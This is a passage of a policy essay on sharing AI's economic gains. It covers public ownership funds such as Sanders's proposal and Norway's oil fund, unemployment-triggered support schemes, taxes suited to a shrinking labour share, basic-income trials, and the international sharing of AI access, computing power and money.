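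The Norwegian fund is also very large relative to the country's population, at $300,000 per person. A 3% withdrawal provides about $9,000 of public spending per Norwegian every year. Sanders's $7 trillion would be about $20,000 per American. Even though he proposes to take half of the industry, his dividend would be modest because so many Americans would share it.

Norway's timing is the most useful part of its example. In 1963, six years before anyone found a major oil field there, the government declared that any resources under its continental shelf belonged to the state, so nobody later had to take the oil from an owner who had already grown rich on it. Norway decided how to save the income much later. Production began in 1971, but parliament passed the law creating the fund only in 1990, and the first deposit came in 1996.

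### Are AI shares like oil?

A government that tries to copy this with AI starts from a weaker position. Norway and Alaska owned the ground and sold companies the right to drill, whereas AI companies already own their models. Whether the public has a prior claim to those models depends on contested arguments about common inheritance.

Oil companies pay royalties in cash on each barrel they sell, whether or not they make a profit, but shareholders get cash only if the company can spare it. AI companies also need constant investment to stay competitive. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has about $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, and about $71 billion of that falls due within a year. If it paid dividends, it would have to raise the same amount from somebody else.

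A fund could hold its shares without demanding dividends, let them grow in value, and start paying households later. That would be enough for people who mainly fear losing power to the owners of AI, but it would not help someone who needs money this year.

A public stake also shrinks as companies issue new shares to investors and staff. Anthropic based its fund's 5% on the number of shares that existed at the end of June, then issued well over a billion more in November, so the fund's stake was below 5% from the first day of trading. A law would have to require top-ups if the public was meant to keep a fixed share for decades.

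The federal government already takes 21% of American companies' taxable profits through the corporate tax, which is rather like owning a fifth of every company without a vote. Raising the rate would be simpler than creating a fund to hold shares, and it would cover every firm that gains from AI, including a bank that uses it to replace its clerks. For people who trust future legislatures, that is a strong argument for relying on the tax instead. But the tax raises nothing from a company that has no profits, and the next Congress can cut it with an ordinary vote. Congress could also sell off a public fund with an ordinary vote, though the public would at least get the proceeds.

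### When the regulator is also an owner

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason to never let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but it can't stop a later Congress from rescuing the companies with other money. Politicians might find a rescue hard to resist if every voter's cheque depended on it.

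The commission would also have to choose between its two purposes. Suppose a new product would replace many office workers but raise the fund's value by 10%. Blocking it would cost each American about $100 a year. The commission might still block it, but a worker whose own job was safe would have reason to complain.

Governments can own and regulate the same industry. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and a separate agency enforces safety on its platforms. The agency's budget doesn't depend on Equinor's profits, and its inspectors don't sit on the company's board. Sanders's plan instead relies on the owners of the shares to do some of the regulating. Cameron reasonably asks why anyone who wants to regulate AI companies wouldn't just pass a regulation. An ordinary safety law also applies to companies in which the public owns no shares.

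A fund without votes, like Anthropic's, would avoid most of this conflict, but it would give the public no say in what the companies do. Ordinary shares don't provide much say either. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, which leaves 49.9% for all the ordinary shares combined. The trust that Shah chairs separately elects four of the seven directors. Unless a law overrode such a structure, a public commission could lose every vote even if it owned half of the company's stock.

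It seems better to treat money and control as separate demands. People who want a share of the gains can ask for non-voting stock, which companies will give up more readily than voting stock. People who want to stop dangerous or destructive uses of AI need laws, whoever owns the shares.

### What investors would do

The threshold in Sanders's bill would discourage some companies from growing past it. If a start-up with $199 million in annual sales and a market value of $4 billion signed one more large customer, the public would take half of its stock and its existing owners would lose $2 billion. They would want to cross the threshold only if they expected doing so to more than double the company's value. Some would stay small, sell to a foreign buyer or try to reclassify their sales. The bill has rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax, but investors could still choose to fund new start-ups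 outside America.

In theory, a tax on existing shares wouldn't discourage new investment if everyone believed it would never be repeated, because the money is already in the companies. But Sanders's tax would also apply to later companies, and even if the bill left them out, investors who had just lost half of their holdings would reasonably expect a second levy. The tax could also reduce the dividend by lowering valuations. Cameron doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion once the government had seized half of each company and announced that it wanted to slow them down.

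Anthropic's share sale shows, however, that investors will back a company that has just given away 5% of itself. Anthropic announced its fund a month before the sale, and investors still paid $83 a share, above the company's suggested range of $70 to $78. According to Zinner, Anthropic will keep about $117 billion after fees from the public offering and a private sale to its suppliers and other technology companies. The share price might have been higher without the fund. Investors also knew the terms in advance, and Anthropic had chosen those terms itself.

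The government could avoid scaring investors by paying for its shares. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic would cost about $75 billion, which the United States could borrow. Taxpayers would then carry the risk, and if the price halved, they would lose more than $37 billion. Sanders can promise that the public will not lose money in a crash because it would have paid nothing for the stock. But the cost of a tax falls on the present owners, who include pension savers as well as billionaires.

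### Who is left out

Sanders's fund would pay nobody outside America, and countries such as Kenya mostly can't tax the companies in it, but other governments can still buy shares in them. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a national dividend fund. Since most leading AI companies are American, such a fund would probably have to buy their shares at the market price to capture their growth. Norway's fund has owned large stakes in American technology companies for years, so this works for a country with money to invest, but it is much less help to Kenya. Anthropic's fund could pay people anywhere, and one of its managers knows poor countries' health systems well, but the company hasn't said that it will pay people abroad.

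American voters may prefer to keep the money at home, and they may not want the cheques at all. In a 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% supported a universal basic income to help Americans who lose their jobs because of advances in AI. In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked about a federal payment of about $1,000 a month to all adult citizens, whether or not they work, and 45% were in favour and 54% against. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and neither covered share ownership. People may well feel differently about a dividend from something they own, as Alaskans seem to. In 2025, about 70% of American college students told Harvard's Institute of Politics that they saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, which suggests they would welcome some protection but doesn't show which kind.

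### A cheque that depends on one industry

If AI shares lost half their value, a dividend set at 5% of that value would fall from about $1,000 to $500. Sanders's bill bases the dividend on an average of past values, which would spread the fall over a longer period but not prevent it. A fund following Norway's approach would gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad range of other assets.

Workers, though, have some reason to own AI companies in particular. When AI does well, a translator's wages fall, but her AI shares should rise. If AI disappoints, her shares lose value, but she probably keeps her clients. The shares therefore insure her against being replaced, and do so more precisely than a fund spread across the whole economy would. This insurance fails if AI puts her out of work while competition keeps developers' profits low, or if a crash in AI shares causes a recession in which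 she loses her work too.

An equal dividend is also poorly targeted as insurance against lost income. A translator whose income fell by $25,000 would get $1,023, about 4% of her loss, and a neighbour whose pay had risen would get the same amount. The same $350 billion a year could fully cover losses of $25,000 each for 14 million people if it went only to those who had lost income.

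## Support that grows with job losses

American unemployment insurance automatically pays out more when layoffs rise and less when people find work again. Several proposals would extend this principle to AI, so that governments would spend little while AI's effect on jobs was small and a great deal if it became large.

A law that ties support to job losses could appeal to people who disagree about AGI. Those who expect few job losses would expect it to cost little, and those who expect mass unemployment would want it in place. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues on similar grounds for developing policies now, so that governments can speed them up or adjust them as disruption deepens. Such a law works only if the measurements detect the harm in time and the money is then paid.

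### Three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed plan of this kind, its *Economic Policy Framework*, in June. It recommends responses for the United States at about 5% unemployment, about 10%, and rates above any historical peak. Unemployment was then 4.3%, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), but Anthropic treats 5% as the baseline economy and wants the measures at that level to start now.

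Parts of the plan would apply regardless of unemployment. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies and a requirement that AI developers, including itself, report how customers use their models and what happens to jobs. A small government unit would track the results and issue warnings. States would also replace the computer systems that run unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many of these systems broke down, took months to deliver emergency extensions, and paid out billions of dollars in error.

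At 5%, the aim is to help people change jobs. Wage insurance, for example, replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. If a scheme covered half the loss, a translator who went from $62,000 to $42,000 would get $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes pay for themselves because people return to work sooner, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Anthropic also proposes training grants tied to particular employers, easier entry to licensed occupations, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles. It would widen access to capital accounts at this level too, since they need years to grow.

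At 10%, the emphasis moves to income. Unemployment benefits would last longer, automatically and in every state. People who had used up their benefits, or had never found a first job, could get monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules on how fast firms replace workers. These rules would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest.

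Anthropic does not say which historical peak in unemployment marks the highest level. The monthly rate reached 14.8% in April 2020, and the yearly rate reached about 25% in the Depression. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, the gap between those figures is about 17 million people. Above whichever peak is used, benefits would gradually stop reflecting people's old wages and converge on a common floor, since it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner for years. Anthropic lists basic income, public funds and new taxes as candidates for this level but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. That is honest, but it leaves the plan least detailed at the level where people would need the most help.

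The levels also conflict. Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff both tie support to having a job, which would be a mistake if most people could no longer find one. Anthropic expects some of the early measures to be phased out in that case, though firms collecting the credits would presumably object.

Amodei makes much the same proposals in his own essay. He would readily accept the inefficiency of paying firms to keep workers, because he expects growth from AI to cover the cost. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would move to long-term income support such as a basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He sees these measures mainly as a way to give people time to work out how to find purpose without jobs.

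According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy proposes more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash payments and training vouchers. These would start automatically when certain indicators crossed set thresholds, and end once conditions stabilised. But conditions can stabilise without recovering. If unemployment rose from 4% to 12% and stayed there, a rule based on stability would end support for people who were still out of work. OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay, which would share some of the gains from AI as free time, and it would help displaced workers move into jobs such as childcare and nursing.

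### Starting small, or buying insurance

Korinek has suggested starting a basic income before anyone needs it, at a very low level, and raising it as automation advances. At $25 a month, for example, paying everyone in the United States would cost about $103 billion a year, or 0.3% of national output. The money would make little difference to people, but the government would have working payment details for the whole population, and in an emergency Congress would only have to change the amount. People also defend payments they already receive. The weakness is that Congress would still have to approve the increase, and a programme that stayed at $25 a month could become an excuse for doing nothing else.

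Unlike a basic income, Anthropic's basic-needs payments would partly depend on work, with more for people who take jobs in fields with worker shortages, such as elder care. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) cites an earlier result by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that if paid work becomes nearly worthless economically, requiring it helps only if it benefits other people or if people underestimate how much good it does them. Otherwise, people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work.

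The economist Robin Hanson would rely on insurance that people could buy now and that would pay out if machines took most jobs. An ordinary insurer would go bankrupt if half the country claimed at once, so the policies must be backed by assets that would keep their value in that event, such as shares in a wide range of companies. A trustee could hold the shares and sell two claims on them. One would pay if, say, labour's share of national income had fallen below 30% by 2046, and the other would pay if it hadn't. Someone who already owned a lot of AI stock would be rich in the first case anyway, so they might sell that claim to someone whose job is at risk, such as a translator.

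Such a policy would be hard for a government to cancel because it is a private contract, but it would be expensive. If the chance of mass automation is 10%, a fair policy pays about $10 for every $1 of premium, before interest and fees. To replace ten years of a typical $62,000 salary, a worker would have to pay about $62,000 up front. People with savings could buy some cover, but a cleaner with no savings would need the government to buy it for her with taxpayers' money.

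### A payment tied to the labour share

Unemployment measures how many people have been hurt by losing their jobs, but a payment linked to the labour share would grow whenever owners' share of income rose, even if nobody lost a job.

Here is one possible rule, with invented numbers. Everyone gets a yearly payment equal to 1% of output per person, plus half a percentage point more for each point by which the labour share is below 60%. If output per person starts at $90,000, the results might be:

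| Labour share | Output per person | Wages per person | Yearly payment per person | Cost as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $90,000 | $54,000 | $900 | 1% |
| 55% | $100,000 | $55,000 | $3,500 | 3.5% |
| 40% | $150,000 | $60,000 | $16,500 | 11% |
| 20% | $300,000 | $60,000 | $63,000 | 21% |

Average wages never fall in this table, so a rule tied only to average wages would pay nothing extra. By the last row, though, the payment in the table is larger than the average wage. The table's rule works less well if AI moves income to owners without growing the economy. If output stayed at $90,000 and the labour share fell to 40%, wages per person would fall by $18,000 and the payment would rise by only $9,000.

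The labour share is also awkward to write into law. Statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for his work and how much is a return on his van and tools. An executive's share award can count as pay. Under this rule, an error of one percentage point would change the payment by $450 a person, or about $150 billion in total. Profits also tend to fall faster than wages at the start of a recession, which pushes the labour share up, so the payment could shrink just as people were losing their jobs. Averaging the figure over several years would help, but the payment would respond more slowly. It would be simpler to keep unemployment insurance for recessions and use the labour share only for the long-term payment.

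### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a tax on wages could raise. If *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls, the maximum as a fraction of output is:

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

With *ε* at 0.5, a wage tax could raise up to 50% of output when workers receive two-thirds of income, roughly their current share. The limit falls to 18% at a labour share of 20%, and to about 5% at a labour share of 5%. American governments currently collect around 25% of output in taxes of all kinds. If the labour share fell below about 29%, no wage tax could raise that much, and one that came close would have to take nearly nine-tenths of people's pay. If output had grown enormously, 5% of it might still be a large sum, but it would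 be a small part of what could be shared.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. A steady 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, because both wages and wealth buy less. Shareholders who have never had a job would therefore pay it too, but it wouldn't discourage saving the way a tax on investment returns would. Replacing all existing American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%.

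On its own, a consumption tax takes a bigger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn. An equal payment to everyone reverses this. If a 10% tax funded the payment and average spending were $50,000, each person would get $5,000. Someone who spent $20,000 would gain $3,000 after paying the tax, while someone who spent $200,000 would lose $15,000.

But the tax collects nothing from a fortune until its owner spends it, so a billionaire who keeps reinvesting could buy companies for decades and pay very little. That hardly matters in Korinek and Lockwood's model, where wealth is useful only for consumption, but people who worry that owners will gain political power have reason to want a tax on capital as well.

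City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'* reports that OpenAI wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. The Decoder adds that the company proposes higher capital gains taxes at the top and a tax on companies' "sustained AI-driven returns". Anthropic's list for the highest level of unemployment includes levies on AI use, which governments could base on computing power, revenue or tokens, the small chunks of text developers use to measure model usage.

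ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) objects to any tax on AI use because it would make a productive technology more expensive to adopt. Korinek and Lockwood largely agree about the near future. They would tax tokens when a consumer buys them, as with an ordinary sales tax, and leave business use untaxed. If a bakery paid tax on AI that planned its deliveries but not on a delivery service that did the same job worse, it might choose the worse option. Someone who wants to slow the replacement of workers may see this as an advantage of taxing business use. The choice therefore depends on whether a government wants to slow automation as well as raise money, since taxing only final use raises money with less waste.

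A tax on unusually high profits looks better still, since a company that would have invested without the tax will still invest. But it is hard to tell excess profit from a lucky success that only makes up for failures elsewhere. If ten start-ups each spend $10 million and nine fail, the tenth has to earn $100 million for the group to break even. A tax that treated most of that $100 million as a windfall would discourage people from funding the next ten.

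Korinek and Lockwood favour a yearly tax on AI capital if autonomous AI systems come to use most resources themselves. The tax rate would equal the rate at which people discount the future, which is about 4% in their simplest model. If the AI systems grew by 10% a year, the tax would give people a little under half of that growth and leave the rest to compound.

All of these taxes would take time to set up. The United States has no national sales tax, and Congress could not create one in the month unemployment reached 10%. Korinek and Lockwood recommend building up consumption taxes now, before labour income shrinks. So even people who want to wait for evidence before making payments have a reason to prepare the tax system early.

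### Which triggers would have fired

The best evidence so far on AI and jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, while employment in the three least exposed groups had grown by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

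Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. It came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is evidence against one of the main rival explanations. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

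Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not clearly differ from that at other firms. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

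Different triggers would have given opposite answers on these facts:

| Possible trigger | What the data showed | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 5% or 10% | 4.3% in the United States in June 2026 | No |
| A fall in total employment | Up about 6% since November 2022 at the ADP firms | No |
| More people leaving or losing exposed jobs | Not the main change at the ADP firms | Probably not |
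| Lower base pay in exposed jobs | Little change | No |
| Young workers in exposed jobs 10% behind their peers | 15% behind in July 2025, 19% in June 2026 | Yes, by July 2025 |

The national unemployment rate detects this kind of harm poorly. If a million young Americans failed to find a first job, the rate would rise by at most 0.6 percentage points, and by less if some of them went back to college, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose a town has 95 people in work and 5 looking for it. If ten workers lose their jobs and keep looking, unemployment rises from 5% to 15%, but if all ten give up, it rises to just 5.6%. The rate also doesn't change when a translator still has clients but earns half as much.

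Anthropic acknowledges this and says governments should also watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. But it doesn't attach any payment to those signals, and its own forecasts suggest that it should. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models the American economy. In its middle scenario for 2030, output is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI, a gain of more than $2 trillion a year. Employment in cognitive occupations is 3.9% lower than in mid-2026 and many office workers are worse off, but unemployment is only 4.6%.

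The support would also miss the people affected first. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance are for people who had a job and lost it, but the clearest change so far is that graduates are not getting hired. Anthropic's basic-needs payments would cover them, but only once unemployment reaches 10%. The rate is now 4.3%, so nearly ten million more Americans would have to be out of work before the payments began. It would make more sense to open those payments to young people now, given the hiring gap, and keep the 10% threshold for the rest of the package.

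More sensitive triggers will sometimes fire by mistake. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. Unemployment crossed that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger starts. Giving a million jobless graduates $1,000 a month for six months would cost $6 billion, and the money would at least go to people without work. It would be a much bigger problem to start a permanent basic income by mistake.

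Payments probably also shouldn't depend on proof that AI caused the losses. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies made for other reasons, and that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect. A trigger based on the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is meant to isolate AI's effect, but a young Canadian would get nothing from it if hiring had fallen equally in both, even though she would need the money just as much.

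### Rules that lawmakers can rewrite

Official figures also arrive late. The unemployment rate comes out about a week after the month ends, but the government revises its labour share figures for years. If a law triggers support only after three bad months in a row, and the benefit office then needs two more to start paying, someone who lost her job in January might get nothing until June.

A bigger risk is that the legislature changes the trigger. In 1970 Congress created a programme called Extended Benefits, which lengthens unemployment insurance when joblessness is high. In 1981 it abolished the national trigger and raised the thresholds for individual states. By the time unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, Congress had needed to pass a separate emergency programme. Anthropic notes that the triggers still tend to fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass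 further laws to supplement them.

An automatic rule is still better than none because supporters don't have to assemble a majority in the middle of a crisis. The payments start unless opponents assemble a majority to stop them. This protects people much better against a slow legislature than against a hostile one, and the advantage disappears if ordinary voters have already lost their influence, as people who worry about lock-in fear.

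### What cash trials have found

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the largest American trial of a basic income in recent years, with some of the funding from Altman. It randomly assigned 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000 a year.

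Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so their other income fell by about 13 cents for each extra dollar. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent much of the freed time on leisure and did not move into clearly better jobs. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains then faded.

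The payments were disappointing as a way to help people into better work, but they succeeded in letting poor people live on more, since nearly nine-tenths of the money remained as extra income.

Trials elsewhere have mostly found smaller effects on work. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep it if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, but the government tightened the rules for ordinary benefits at the same time, which makes the comparison less reliable. In Germany, 122 people who lived alone on low or middle incomes got €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as did the comparison group.

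These trials provide little evidence about the effects of a permanent national income. People have little reason to leave a career for three years of payments when they will need the work again in the fourth. The trials paid only a few thousand people, too few to push up rents or wages across a country, and the payments didn't require higher taxes. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output, and the taxes might affect how much people work as much as the payments would. No trial has taken place where most jobs had disappeared. Huamani reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to research that includes new trials, but a trial can't reproduce those conditions.

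A trial in Kenya provides the closest evidence on whether permanence matters. The charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month, promising twelve years of payments in 44 villages and two years in 80 others. After about two years, when both groups had received the same amount, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall drop in work in either group. But people who expected twelve years of payments had started more businesses, and many had pooled their money in savings clubs to make larger purchases. The promise of future payments changed how they used the money they already had. A payment that starts when unemployment reaches 10% and stops when it falls to 8% would be much harder to plan around.

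## Sharing access, computing power and money between countries

Foreign donors paid for the Kenyan cash trial. Few schemes for sharing AI's gains would send anything to Kenya, because governments mostly tax and pay their own residents. Sanders's fund would cover about 342 million people, or 4% of humanity. If it divided its $350 billion a year among everyone alive, each person would get about $44 instead of $1,023. For someone living on $3 a day, $44 is about two weeks' income.

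### No tax office for the world

A country that shares the gains from AI too narrowly at first can correct the mistake later, as long as its legislature can still tax those who gained most. But a legislature can't correct unequal sharing between countries this way. If American companies earn most of the profit from AI in 2040, Kenya's parliament can't vote to take a tenth of it, even if Kenya has a good claim to a share.

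In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed in outline that countries could tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals make from local customers, even if the company has no local office. The treaty to implement this could not take effect without the United States, and Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. Foreign aid is the other way to redistribute gains after they have been made. But in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income, according to Dennis and colleagues.

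An early agreement is therefore worth more between countries than within one. Poorer countries also have more to bargain with now, since leading states want their markets and their help in enforcing controls on chip exports. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, which is a reason to settle terms before then. But the lack of a world government also makes an early promise easier to break. An agreement must either set terms that leading states will still want to honour later or hand over something that nobody can take back.

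### Who uses AI now

Microsoft uses anonymised data from its own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with later figures from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

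| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States has most of the leading developers but ranks only 21st in AI use, so people don't need a domestic AI industry to use AI. South Africa's rate of AI use in the first quarter was 23.1%, IT-Online reports, slightly above Japan's 22.5%.

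Microsoft stresses that the gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use rose by about a quarter in both groups over that time, so people in the North are still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

The figures are least reliable for the poorest countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that many countries in sub-Saharan Africa are given their region's average because Microsoft has too little data on them. The figures may also be too low, since a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 56% of American adults were using AI by November 2025.

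Much of the gap in AI use comes from gaps in electricity, internet access and digital skills. In the South, 89% of people have electricity, compared with 98% in the North, 66% use the internet, compared with 90%, and 48% have basic digital skills, compared with 70%. For every 100 people with basic skills, there are about 39 AI users in the North and 32 in the South. If the South had the North's level of skills and nothing else changed, about 22% of its people would use AI instead of 15%, which would close more than half of the gap. This estimate is rough, because people who are still offline may be poorer and less interested in AI than those who already have the skills.

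Language also affects how much countries use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, used AI less even after accounting for income and internet access. AI use in South Korea jumped after OpenAI released a model that was much better in Korean. Developers can share the benefits of AI more widely just by making it work in more languages.

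### Chips, data and skills

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things countries could share: the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money made from those systems.

Sharing resources means providing computing power, trained people, data, and information about how to train models. Local developers receive these first, and everyone else benefits only if those developers build something useful. The main aim is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, choose and regulate technology without outside control.

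Governments could pool computing power, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, and give researchers in poorer countries time on the machines. They could also pay those researchers' bills for cloud computing, or renting chips over the internet. Renting chips is more flexible than owning them, but the owner can withdraw them. A university in Accra would need only a good connection to use rented chips, whereas its own would also need steady electricity, cooling and maintenance engineers.

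One resource is often little use without the others. If a university has chips but no AI researchers, the chips will go unused. If it trains researchers but has no chips, they will probably leave. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there, and the best-paid researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Without local jobs, a training programme may mostly prepare people to work for companies abroad.

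The sums offered are also small compared with the cost of building a leading model. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to help developing countries build AI skills and get access to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $78 million of computing power to train, so the whole pledge would have paid for roughly one such training run. The money would go much further if developers used it to adapt existing models to local crops, diseases and languages.

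### Access to finished systems

Most people can benefit from AI without building it. A company can let them use it through an app, let other firms build it into their products, or publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone can download and run the model. Sharing access mainly helps raise productivity and improve services. It does little for a country's independence unless the weights are published.

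Price is one barrier to access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was more than a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading AI developer had tried this, but in August 2025 OpenAI began selling a plan in India that was more limited than Plus and cost less than $5 a month.

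A lower price doesn't help people who are offline. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people used the internet in 2023. One study found that 47% of people in the region's cities had access, compared with 12% in the countryside, and women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Free chatbots would therefore reach men in cities first, but a clinic that used AI to read X-rays would also help patients who had never owned a phone. Dennis and colleagues suggest that donors promise to buy such tools if somebody develops them, an approach that has worked for vaccines.

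Published weights are the most secure kind of access because the developer can't take them back. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and the Indian government has made open models a core part of its AI programme. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, but a firm in Lagos that rents them can switch to another cloud provider and keep the model. But a company that publishes this year's model has no obligation to publish next year's, and may stop once its models become more valuable or more dangerous.

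### A slice of computing power for everyone

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman suggested that everyone might one day get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, resell or donate to something like cancer research. In *Three Observations* he again raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth.

The value of giving everyone a share of AI computing power depends mostly on whether people can sell their shares. If they can, a farmer without electricity could sell hers to a company in Singapore, and the scheme would work much like a cash payment. Otherwise, it would help only people who are already online and have a use for a lot of AI. If developers set aside a tenth of computing power worth $500 billion a year, each of 8 billion people would get a share worth $6.25 a year.

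The value of a slice also depends on how the scheme defines it. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed amount of computing power worth $100 today will be worth about $3 in ten years. A fixed percentage of the world's capacity would grow with the industry, more like owning shares. Either way, the machines would stay in somebody else's data centre, and the government of the country hosting them could order the owner to cut foreigners off.

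### Money

People can use money even if they have no electricity, and they don't have to spend it on AI. Sharing money is therefore the best way to reduce poverty or to compensate people abroad who lose their jobs to AI. Call centres in the Philippines, for example, exist largely because wages there are low, which is less of an advantage if AI can handle the calls.

AI companies could pay people directly, or governments could tax the companies and spend more on aid. Another option is an international fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. The fund's value would rise when AI companies did well, which is probably also when workers would be losing call-centre jobs to AI.

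Somebody would have to choose a formula for dividing the money. If a fund split $10 billion equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about $52 million, or about $5,000 for each person in Tuvalu and less than 4 cents for each person in India. Splitting it by population would give everyone about $1.25. Paying governments risks theft, while paying people directly lets foreigners decide who gets what inside another country. Either way, money alone does little to give a country a say in how others build AI.

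### Access in return for safety

A country without a leading AI company may suspect that international safety rules are a way to keep it behind. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering such countries access to AI if they follow the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and how control over computing power could help put them into practice.

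An example with invented numbers shows why both sides might accept. A country is considering a $10 billion project to build its own advanced model, with a 20% chance of producing something worth $60 billion, so its expected gain is $2 billion. But its engineers plan to skip most safety tests, which creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage worldwide. The country would suffer 2% of that damage, so its expected loss is $0.4 billion and the project still looks worth $1.6 billion to it.

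A leading state that would suffer a quarter of the damage expects to lose $5 billion. It offers the country $3 billion worth of access to its own models if the country drops the project and lets inspectors in. The country gets $3 billion instead of $1.6 billion, and the leading state spends at most $3 billion to avoid the expected $5 billion loss.

The effect of sharing depends heavily on what the leading state shares. If it shared training methods that doubled the project's chance of success, the project would be worth $13.6 billion to the country, giving it much more reason to go ahead.

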